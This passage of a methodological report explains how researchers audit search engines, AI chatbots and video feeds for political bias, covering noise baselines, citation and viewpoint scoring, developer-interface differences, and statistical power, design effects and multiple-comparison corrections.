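| Test account | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
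| Comparison account | A, C, B, D, E, F, I, J |

The accounts share six of the ten different results they saw, so the index is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. If the comparison account and its twin share seven of their eight results, their index is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. Noise would then explain much of the difference between the accounts, and only the remaining gap of 0.18 would suggest personalisation. The index does not reflect the order of results, such as the swap of B and C, so Hannák and colleagues measured order separately.

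Differences of this size occur in practice. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) found an average index of 0.58 between users who entered the same election-related term on the same day. Because these were real users rather than matched accounts searching simultaneously, the figure may reflect timing and location as well as anything Google had inferred about their interests.

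Hannák and colleagues also paid 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run 80 searches each, while fresh accounts ran the same searches at the same time. After subtracting the noise, they attributed differences in 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalisation. Political queries were among the most personalised, but most of the personalisation on Google reflected location. The team then created accounts that differed in traits such as age, income and search history. Only login status and IP address measurably affected the results. The tests took place in 2012 and 2013, and the researchers warn that search companies constantly adjust their systems.

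### What Google showed partisans and what they chose

Researchers next recorded what supporters of each party saw in their own searches. Soon after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues had 187 participants install a browser extension that saved their results pages (*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, 2018). They scored each website by comparing the proportions of registered Republicans and Democrats who had posted links to it on Twitter. Scores run from −1, for a site only Democrats shared, to +1, for one only Republicans shared.

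The study found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which a search engine mainly shows people what suits their existing views. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ordering moved the average to the right. For example, if three results score 0.2, 0 and −0.5 from top to bottom, with negative scores leaning left, their plain average is −0.1. If the first gets 50% of users' attention, the second 30% and the third 20%, the weighted average is 0. This does not show that Google favoured the right, because the score describes a site's audience, not the content of its pages.

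*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) compared what people saw with what they chose. According to Northeastern University, the version published in *Nature* in 2023 covered 275 participants in 2018 and 418 in 2020. The table uses the preprint's figures to show how far apart strong Republicans and strong Democrats were on the same scale.

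| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap between what Google showed the two groups was about as large as the gap between the scores of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Part of it came from differences in the users' ages and in what they searched for. Both groups chose more partisan sites than Google showed them.

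This is good evidence against the idea that Google shows Americans very different results depending on their politics. It is weaker evidence about whether the results are balanced overall because, like the audit of X that used balanced accounts, the method compares users with each other and could miss a bias that affects everybody.

### Robert Epstein's claims

Robert Epstein, a psychologist and former editor of *Psychology Today*, argues that Google tilts everybody's results in favour of the left. His best evidence is a set of experiments he published in 2015 with Ronald Robertson, who later led both of the Google studies above. Participants said which candidate they preferred, read search results arranged to favour one candidate, and then answered again. Many moved towards the favoured candidate. Even a prominent critic, Katharina Zweig, accepts that the order of results can influence voters.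 If a search engine tilted everybody's results, users would have no normal results to compare them with.

The dispute is mostly about the size of the effect and whether Google has ever used it. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, recalculates the first experiment. In a group of 34 that saw results favouring candidate A, A's support rose from 8 to 22. In a second group of 34 that saw results favouring candidate B, B's support rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two increases and divided them by the combined starting support:

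(14 + 1) ÷ (8 + 23) = 48%

They later described this measure as the proportion of undecided voters whom a search engine could sway. Zweig objects that a search engine would favour one candidate, not both. The sum makes more sense as an estimate of the change in the winning margin, since a voter who switches moves a vote from one side to the other. But it does not measure the share of people persuaded, and in this experiment nearly all the movement was towards one candidate.

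The first two experiments also asked Americans about Australian politicians they barely knew. In the third, 2,150 people in India considered candidates in a real, upcoming election, and the three groups moved towards the candidates favoured in their search results by only 4%, 2% and 4%. Epstein has often cited much larger figures of 20% and 80%. Zweig traces the 20% figure to a calculation that left out people who had abandoned the favoured candidate, and the 80% figure to one of many subgroups.

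None of these experiments tested Google's real rankings. For the 2016 election, Epstein combined data from 95 voters with a formula from the 2015 research to estimate how many votes Google had shifted to Hillary Clinton, The Daily Signal reported. Nobody observed those votes changing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in December 2018 that the company had investigated Epstein's findings and found the method flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the estimate is weak regardless of its objections. A slant in 95 people's results would justify a larger audit with a stated baseline, but it is too little evidence for a national vote count.

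### Neutral questions before the 2024 elections

Earlier audits generally found that Google drew its news from a few popular outlets, which leaned left, according to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025). A more recent audit counted parties and issues instead of sources and found a skew in the other direction.

For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues tested Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo in the week before each of the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Their bots searched from five European countries and 15 US counties, using fresh browsers and local IP addresses. The queries named no party or politician. The team collected 4,358 first pages of results and recorded which parties, politicians and issues appeared in the headlines and web addresses.

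In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. The researchers did not assume that every family deserved equal attention. They compared Google's results with three other standards:

| Standard | Radical right's share of Google's political mentions, compared with the standard |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 30 percentage points higher |
| Previous election results | 32 points higher |
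| Coverage in popular news outlets | 17 points higher |

Heavy news coverage of the radical right therefore explains some but not all of the excess. All four search engines showed the pattern, so one company's decision is unlikely to explain it, although Yahoo and DuckDuckGo rely heavily on Bing.

In the United States, Google's results mentioned the two parties about equally. But when the bots asked which issues mattered, 83% of the issues in Google's results were ones that surveys found more important to Republican voters. The other search engines were more balanced. Google's figure depends partly on how the researchers classified the economy, which matters to voters of both parties. Without the economy, it was 62%.

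These counts measure attention, not approval. The team did not measure tone, so a headline such as "Far right faces defeat" would count as a mention of the radical right. If that headline came from a newspaper with mostly left-wing readers, an audit of sources would count the same result as left-leaning, so the older and newer findings can both be correct. Damião and colleagues argue that attention can influence votes regardless of tone, but that would not show that the results favour the radical right's arguments.

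### One prompt, many answers

The boundary between search engines and chatbots has become less clear. Google puts AI summaries above its links, chatbots search the web, and the EU now classes ChatGPT as a search engine for regulatory purposes (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). But AI answers need a different kind of audit because they vary much more at random. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random from the likely continuations, and answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero.

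A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer is only a sample. If it lists the Democrats' arguments first when asked about immigration, the auditor has to repeat the question to find out whether it usually does so. Repeating the exact wording measures random variation. Rephrasing the question tests whether the result depends on the wording, and asking again on another day can reveal changes to the model.

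Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives a way to decide how often to repeat each prompt. The reliability of a comparison between prompts depends on how much the answers differ from prompt to prompt and how much they vary when the prompt stays the same:

reliability = V(prompts) ÷ (V(prompts) + V(repeats) ÷ n)

A reliability of 0.8 requires n = 4 × V(repeats) ÷ V(prompts), where n is the number of repeats and V is the variance, a measure of how widely results are spread. If V(repeats) is 1 and V(prompts) is 2, two repeats are enough. If V(repeats) is still 1 but V(prompts) is only 0.1, the auditor needs 40 repeats.

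In Żatuchin's data, five repeats gave a reliability of 0.96 for 250 distinct questions, but only 0.27 for five versions of one question. The second case is closer to most political audits, where the prompts may differ only in the name of a party. The data all concern brand recommendations, and the method is part of a commercial product from a company linked to the research. Żatuchin has also withdrawn earlier recommended repeat counts that relied on synthetic data. The advice to run a small pilot and calculate the number of repeats from it is sensible, but detecting a political gap of a given size also requires a power calculation.

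Repeating queries more often doesn't make up for a narrow set of questions. An auditor who asks a chatbot "Who should I vote for?" a thousand times learns a lot about how it answers that question but little about how it handles abortion or taxes. As with matched posts, the questions need to cover many topics and both sides' viewpoints, and each question needs several wordings.

AI answers can also change over time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), led by Sarah Cen, followed models through the 2024 US campaign and collected 16 million responses. Part of the study measured how strongly the models associated candidates with various adjectives. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent", Fortune (2025) reported. Harris gained on "charismatic" and "compassionate", while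 Trump gained on "competent" and "trustworthy". An audit limited to one week in June would have missed these changes. The researchers caution that the news did not necessarily cause them.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that even a named model version can change through unannounced updates. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring instead of occasional studies.

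AI answers may also depend on who is asking. A team at MIT is studying this for the 2026 US elections, and in its early results, answers vary by user. The researchers told the *New York Times* that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### Scoring an answer's viewpoint

Many studies give a language model a political questionnaire and compare its answers with those of parties or voters. They have often found that models lean left. But few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and a model that picks left-wing options when forced to choose may still give a balanced account of an election.

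Damião and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot questions closer to what a voter might type, such as which issues to care about in the US election. They collected 205 answers and counted mentions, as they had for the search engines. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than news coverage would. It also mentioned the Greens more than most of the standards predicted.

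The US results also depended on the standard used. Both chatbots mentioned issues that mattered much more to Republicans almost twice as often as issues that mattered much more to Democrats. But measured against news coverage, ChatGPT did not consistently favour either party's issues. According to the article's discussion, both Google and ChatGPT emphasised Republican issues, but its comparison with outside standards supports this only for Google.

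There is no single standard for a fair answer. News coverage is a reasonable baseline for testing whether a chatbot adds a skew of its own, but a poor one if the concern is that the news already gives one party too much attention. Dividing attention according to polls favours large parties, while dividing it equally favours small ones. For policy questions, a researcher might instead ask each party's supporters whether the answer describes their position fairly.

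Audits should score refusals separately. ChatGPT and Copilot declined some election questions, at rates that varied considerably between countries. The researchers excluded these refusals when they counted mentions, which is reasonable for neutral questions but could hide the main result of a paired test. If a chatbot explains one party's policies and refuses to discuss the other's, its answers might all be accurate and polite, so scoring only the answers could miss the unequal treatment.

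The sample is also too small to describe chatbots in general, and it dates from 2024. ChatGPT had no web access in these tests, so its answers came from what it had learned in training.

### Which sources AI answers cite

When an AI answer includes links, auditors can also examine where its material comes from. The simplest method is to list the cited sites and score them by type, credibility or the politics of their audience. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the sites cited in Google's AI summaries with the ordinary results on the same page. The cited sites were generally more credible, but 29.8% of them did not appear among the first-page results. An audit of Google's ranked links therefore does not cover the summary above them. Google also showed summaries much less often for some queries, which the researchers suspect reflects undisclosed editorial decisions.

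An AI answer can be unreliable even when its sources are credible. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) described a test of how AI tools handled false stories spread by foreign states, conducted with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Chatbots did better than ordinary search links. The AI summaries in search results did worse, though they still disputed the false stories most of the time.

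An AI answer can differ politically from the sources it cites. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) reports that AI browsers' summaries reduced political bias in the news. An answer may also cite a partisan site only to correct it. Citation counts are useful evidence of which sources a system relies on, but an auditor measuring viewpoint has to read how the answer uses them.

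The largest recent collection of election answers comes from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers containing about 1.57 million citations. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, and covered 63 close races in the 2026 US midterms. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations, national news outlets 10.8%, and campaign websites 4.6%.

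The wording of a question strongly affected which sources the systems cited. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to only 8.3%. All the attack questions were about Democratic candidates, so the results don't establish whether the systems would treat attacks on Republicans the same way.

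### Developer interfaces and public products

In the same project's October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Claude gave such answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. This part of the test measured accuracy, not viewpoint, and a wrong registration deadline can harm voters of either party.

NPR reported on the test in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the public website.

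Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the nonprofit's check of the website suggests that the interface does not explain most of the errors. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* describes a banner on the public site, Claude.ai, that directs people with voting questions to a nonpartisan information service. In 2024, Anthropic also put information about the model's out-of-date knowledge in a banner and in the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a chatbot before the user's question. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will provide voting information from the organisation Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. A program that sends questions straight to the model may receive none of this, though a banner would not correct a wrong answer beside it.

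Hannák and colleagues used ordinary search pages because search engines' developer interfaces sometimes returned different results. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tested five AI models through developer interfaces and judged half of the answers inaccurate. They acknowledged in a Las Vegas Sun article that the public chatbots might have answered differently. Researchers still use developer interfaces because these are cheaper and easier to automate.

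Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much difference the choice of interface makes. They sent identical prompts to the developer interfaces and public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, covering seven versions of the systems and nine standard tests. As in the search audits, they sent the paired prompts within seconds of each other. They ran each prompt five times, using a new chat each time with memory turned off.

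Answers from the developer interfaces were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and a repeated prompt was 2.1 points more likely to be scored the same way twice. For ChatGPT, the two routes differed in performance about as much as GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 did. Adding published copies of the companies' system prompts and changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same model, so the cause remains uncertain.

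None of the nine tests measured political slant, and a gap in accuracy does not show which way a gap in slant would go. The direction might be unexpected. For example, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both routes, and the public versions scored as more hostile, although one might expect them to have stricter safeguards.

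The same model can present answers differently on a public website and through a developer interface. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 began every answer on the ChatGPT website with a short preamble about its approach, but did not do so through the developer interface. For political questions, such a preamble could affect how balanced the answer seems. An auditor who needs to use the cheaper developer interface can still send a random sample of the same prompts through the public product and check whether both accuracy and the partisan gap are similar.

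## Noise, sample size and statistical power

Two groups of accounts or messages almost always get slightly different results, even from a platform that treats them alike. Researchers therefore compare the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the platform makes no distinction between the groups. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

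A significance test can produce a false positive, which is a significant result when there is no real difference. With a 0.05 threshold, this is expected in one of every 20 audits of an unbiased platform. An audit can also miss a real difference. Its statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an audit of a given size would detect with that power.

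### How many messages are enough?

To compare two error rates, such as the shares of left-wing and right-wing posts that a platform wrongly removes, an auditor needs roughly this many posts:

n per side = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84, so the first term is about 7.85. If the rates are 4% and 8%, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0736 = 0.112, and the squared difference is 0.0016. The result is 7.85 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 posts per side.

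| Error rate on one side | Error rate on the other | Posts needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | about 6,740 |
| 4% | 6% | about 1,860 |
| 4% | 8% | about 550 |
| 4% | 14% | about 125 |

The 2018 audit of political ad rules had 119 left-leaning and 119 right-leaning ads on Facebook. If Facebook wrongly blocked 4% of one side's ads and 8% of the other's, an audit of that size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. For 80% power, the second rate would have to be about 14%. Matias and colleagues simulated thousands of possible audits beforehand and chose a sample meant to reveal differences of five percentage points. But they assumed that the platforms would publish nearly every ad, and because rates close to zero vary less by chance, a smaller sample seemed sufficient. With a 4% error rate on one side, detecting a rate five points higher on the other takes about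 380 ads per side. The audit accurately reported no evidence of partisan bias, but Facebook could still have blocked one side's ads twice as often.

Small audits also exaggerate the effects they find. With 119 ads per side and true rates of 4% and 8%, an observed gap would have to be about six points or more to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore overstate the true four-point gap.

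Low statistical power has also made null results hard to interpret in other fields. *Do Employers Walk the Talk After All* reanalyses an influential 2005 study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, which compared employers' stated attitudes with their behaviour. The reanalysis suggests that the study lacked the power to detect even a strong association between the two.

### Pairs with different decisions

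The formula above assumes that the two groups of messages are unrelated. For matched pairs, researchers can use McNemar's test:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

In a moderation audit, b is the number of pairs in which the platform rejected only the left-wing version, and c is the number in which it rejected only the right-wing version. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, b is 6 and c is 2, so the result is (6 − 2)² ÷ 8 = 2, which gives a p-value of 0.16. Another 1,000 pairs in which the platform accepted both versions would not change this result, because they add no rejections to either side. If the platform is even-handed, each pair with different decisions is like a coin toss, and six heads in eight tosses is not unusual.

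With so few informative pairs, the choice of test matters. For the same data, the "exact" version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.29 and the mid-p version gives 0.18. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) compares five versions and recommends against the exact one. The exact version's false-positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, so it is needlessly conservative and loses power. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios tested.

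The number of pairs an audit needs depends on how often the two decisions differ. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987. For 5% significance and 80% power it becomes:

pairs = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

Here d is the share of pairs with different decisions and g is the gap between the two rejection rates. In the example, d is 0.08 and g is 0.04, so the auditor needs about 390 pairs. With unrelated messages and the same rejection rates of 10% and 6%, the auditor would need about 720 messages per side. Pairing reduces the sample needed because the two versions share most of the features that might trigger a rejection. Auditors rarely know d in advance, so they must estimate it from a pilot or make a cautious guess.

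### Why 20,000 videos can be worth 770

All these formulas assume independent observations. Videos in one account's feed are not independent, because the platform chose them for the same user. The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in the sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per account and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same account. If 40 accounts each see 500 videos and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or 25.95. Dividing the 20,000 total observations by 25.95 gives an effective sample of about 770 videos.

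| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 5.95 | about 670 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 25.95 | about 770 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 250.95 | about 800 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 5.95 | about 3,360 |

After an account has watched about a hundred videos, watching more adds very little information. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of accounts divided by ρ, the correlation between videos watched by the same account. With 40 accounts and ρ = 0.05, that limit is 800. Spreading 20,000 videos over 200 accounts instead of 40 makes the effective sample more than four times as large.

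Early audits often used very few accounts. *Auditing the audits* describes one by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos, in which eight Twitter accounts each collected 50 tweets twice a day for 30 days. This produced 24,000 tweets, but if tweets collected by the same account had a correlation of 0.05, they would provide only about as much information as 160 independent tweets.

Repeated readings of the same post are so alike that they add little information. For *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded hourly view counts for political videos. Readings of the same video had a correlation of 0.98, so 173,050 readings contained about as much information as 960 videos. Those videos came from a few dozen accounts, and an apparent gap in reach between the two political sides disappeared when the researchers compared accounts.

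The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per account and compare those. Morosini and colleagues averaged each account's daily results before comparing X's two feeds, so a long-lived account counted no more than a short-lived one. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled whole personas, because accounts with the same prompt behave alike. Personas are the right unit to resample, but the study had only 14, and such methods can understate uncertainty when there are few groups. In one of Ibrahim and Girmay's models, for example, the p-value rose from 0.07 to 0.22 after they used a method suited to small numbers of accounts.

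### Measuring noise with identical accounts

Identical accounts, like the twins in the search audits, show how much results vary by chance. If accounts on the same side also differ in their seed videos or locations, their results will vary more than the twins' do. That wider spread is the one to use when planning the sample:

accounts per side = 15.7 × (standard deviation between accounts ÷ gap sought)²

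The standard deviation is how far accounts on the same side typically fall from their average. The figure 15.7 is twice the 7.85 used earlier. By this formula, Morosini and colleagues, with 20 accounts per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more for a single persona.

Żatuchin simulated repeated chatbot prompts, based on brand recommendations, and found that five runs gave only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference. An 80% chance required 15 to 25 runs.

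Auditors can also check how often their analysis finds differences that don't exist. Ibrahim and Girmay shuffled the political labels among their accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real connection between politics and reach. A sound test should then find a significant difference in about 5% of the shuffles. The test that compared accounts found one in 4%, while the test that treated every hourly reading as independent found one in 95%.

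Auditors can test the statistical power of an analysis by adding a bias of known size to the data and counting how often the analysis detects it. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for audits of AI benchmark scores. With 200 test items, its main method detected an added advantage of ten percentage points at least 95% of the time. On a set of maths problems, it detected a five-point advantage only about half the time. An auditor of political bias could do the same by relabelling a few videos in one side's feeds and rerunning the analysis.

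### When the platform changes

If an auditor runs left-leaning accounts in September and right-leaning ones in October, any change to the algorithm in between can look like partisan bias. Running both sets of accounts at the same time prevents this, but a change can still alter the gap between them. If the gap is ten points before an update and zero afterwards, the average of five describes neither period. Auditors should also report results by week and keep a few identical accounts running throughout.

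Findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of the app after three years, which took about nine person-months over five months. It found that the effects of watching, liking and following had changed significantly, and that results depended heavily on the setup. For example, following an account on TikTok's website seemed to do nothing, even for accounts that were not bots. A new result may reflect new videos as much as a new algorithm, and a single repeat can't separate the two.

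### Many outcomes, many analyses

An auditor who tests 20 independent outcomes on an even-handed platform has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less severe and aims to keep false positives to 5% of the reported findings on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. In this invented example, an auditor has looked for a partisan gap on five topics:

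| Topic | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Crime | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Taxes | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Climate | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The auditor finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit, which here is the row for abortion, and treats that result and every one above it as statistically significant. Under the Bonferroni correction, only the immigration result would be significant.

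The result also depends on which tests the auditor groups together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Ibrahim and Girmay found that posts critical of Trump drew more reactions per view than posts supporting him. They reported an adjusted p-value of 0.025 when correcting within that type of outcome, as they had planned, and 0.073 when correcting across all nine tests in the study.

Preregistration means recording the main outcome, sample size, exclusions and analysis before seeing the data. This makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, even unintentionally. Registering the analysis code, as Matias and colleagues did, leaves less room for reinterpretation than describing the analysis in words.

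An analysis plan can still include a debatable choice among several reasonable options. Researchers can address this by running every defensible combination of choices and publishing all the results. Ibrahim and Girmay ran 24 combinations of outcome, language and unit of analysis. Nineteen were significant, but they did not all point the same way. Every analysis that treated hourly readings as independent was significant, compared with half of those that used accounts, so the 19 results shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence for bias. Running all the combinations was useful because it showed that the unit of analysis mattered most, and there were good statistical reasons to prefer accounts.

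### How much bias does a null result rule out?

To support a claim that two groups are equal, the auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out gaps larger than the margin in either direction. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

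In the 2018 audit, Facebook blocked seven of 119 left-leaning ads and three of 119 right-leaning ones. The gap is about three percentage points, with a 90% interval from roughly −1 to +8. This interval includes zero, so the audit does not show bias. It also extends past five points, so an equivalence test with a five-point margin would not show the absence of bias either.

Claims of equality often need more data than claims of difference. If both sides have an error rate of 4%, an auditor needs about 1,650 messages per side for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than two percentage points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) checks whether claims that a compressed AI model performs as well as the original rest on enough data. If the evaluation behind a claim was too small to support it within a two-point margin, or within the claim's own margin, the audit labels the claim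 "underpowered for its own assertion" rather than false. Claims that a platform is unbiased should be checked the same way.

Ibrahim and Girmay also report how large a gap their null result leaves possible. For posts about Trump, their 95% interval excluded gaps in reach above 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every account on one side outperforms every account on the other. They say this rules out moderate-to-large effects, which seems too strong, because a gap of 0.4 would still fit the data. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen account from the favoured side would have greater reach than one from the other side 70% of the time.

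### Labelling errors

Classifiers make mistakes, and more data does not remove them. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of right-leaning videos and wrongly applies that label to 10% of the others. If right-leaning videos really make up 30% of one feed and 20% of another, the classifier will report:

- first feed: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31%
- second feed: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24%

When labelling error rates are the same for both feeds, the errors make real differences harder to find but do not create false ones. If they shrink a true gap of ten points to seven, detecting it takes more than twice as many independent videos.

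Classifier errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the feeds being compared. Suppose 20% of the videos in each of two feeds are right-leaning, and the classifier correctly labels 80% of them in both. If it also wrongly applies the label to 10% of the other videos in one feed and 15% in the other, perhaps because one side uses more sarcasm, the reported shares will be 24% and 28%. A larger sample will only make this false gap look more certain. The same can happen if one side posts in a language that the classifier handles less well, and a majority vote among several models won't help if they all make the same mistake.

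The remedy is to label a random sample by hand for each side and language and work out the error rates separately. The auditor can then correct each share:

true share = (reported share − false-label rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-label rate)

For the first feed above, (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) gives back 30%.

Ibrahim and Girmay balanced their hand-labelled videos by topic, side and language. They also found that the models' labels matched the known position of the account for 92.6% of English videos and 93.4% of Arabic ones, which gave no sign that the models did worse in Arabic. But the hand-labelled samples in these studies are often small. With 100 videos per side and an error rate of about 10%, the difference between the two sides' error rates is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, so an imbalance as large as many reported partisan gaps could go undetected.

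### A plan for a small sock-puppet audit

Suppose a team wants to know whether a video app shows left-leaning and right-leaning accounts equal shares of co-partisan content. The plan below uses an invented standard deviation, but a real team would have to measure it.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Co-partisan share of each account's political videos |
| Effect sought | A gap of 10 percentage points between the two sides |
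| Pilot | 10 accounts per side, with a standard deviation of 12 points |
| Accounts needed | 15.7 × (12 ÷ 10)² = 23 per side, rounded up to 24 |
| Accounts opened | 48 per side, in weekly groups of eight per side for six weeks |
| Noise check | One extra identical twin per side each week |
| Seeding | A fresh random draw for each account from a large set of matched channels |
| Videos | The first 300 recommendations per account |
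| Labels | Three models, checked by hand on 400 videos per side |

The audit team opens twice as many accounts as it needs because many will fail. Ibrahim and colleagues kept 57% of their runs on TikTok, even though their bots paused for an hour after every ten videos to avoid detection. At that rate, 48 accounts would leave about 27. The audit team also compares how many accounts each side loses, since the platform may suspend one side's accounts more often.

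The hand-labellers don't know which side's account received each video. With 400 videos per side, they have a good chance of noticing if the models' error rates differ between the sides by six points or more. The audit is designed to detect a ten-point gap in the models' labels, and the true gap would need to be somewhat larger to produce it.

For the main analysis, the team calculates one share per account and compares the averages of the two sides. It then shuffles the political labels within each week thousands of times to see how often chance produces a gap as large. It registers this analysis, the exclusion rules and an equivalence margin of ten points before opening the first account. The team treats results by topic as secondary and applies a Benjamini–Hochberg correction to them.

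With 24 accounts per side, the 95% interval will extend about seven points on either side of the observed gap. A gap of 12 points would be good evidence of a difference, while a gap of one point would rule out differences larger than ten points. A gap of six points would do neither, and the team should report it as inconclusive. If the two sides really are equal, the audit has about three chances in four of ruling out a ten-point gap, but it is far too small to rule out a five-point gap.

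A pilot of 20 accounts gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from 9 to 18 points. At 18, the team would need 51 accounts per side. After three weeks, one member therefore recalculates the standard deviation within each side and tells the others only that figure, not the averages. If it is above 12, or if too few accounts remain, the team extends the study by up to four weeks. The full four weeks would be enough for a standard deviation of about 17.

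Collection stops after six weeks, or earlier if the platform suspends more than half the accounts two weeks in a row or replaces its feed. If it stops early, the team publishes the results it has, with their wider interval. Nobody compares the two sides before collection ends, because checking five times and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Matias and colleagues suggest that future audits could save effort with sequential tests, which allow early looks at the data but need a stricter threshold at each look.

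## Public counts and removal records: testing claims of hidden suppression

Most public accusations of hidden suppression rest on public data, such as a creator's falling view counts, the number of posts under a hashtag, or the accounts a platform has suspended. This is because anyone can look up a video's view count, while a sock-puppet audit takes months. In a 2022 US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, a drop in engagement was the most common way users concluded that a platform had shadow banned them (44%). Another 42% had checked their visibility from a second account.

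Public counts such as views are easy to misread because they depend on the news, the time of day and whether people want to watch, as well as on how often the platform shows a video. Complaints of suppression are also a biased sample. Among millions of creators, some will by coincidence lose most of their views in any given week just after posting about politics, and those are the creators who complain.

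### The TikTok outage of January 2026

On January 22, 2026, a US-led group of investors took over TikTok's American business. The group included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Users soon complained that TikTok was hiding videos about raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. According to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026), Newsom's office said it had independently confirmed instances of suppression but gave no details. TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre.

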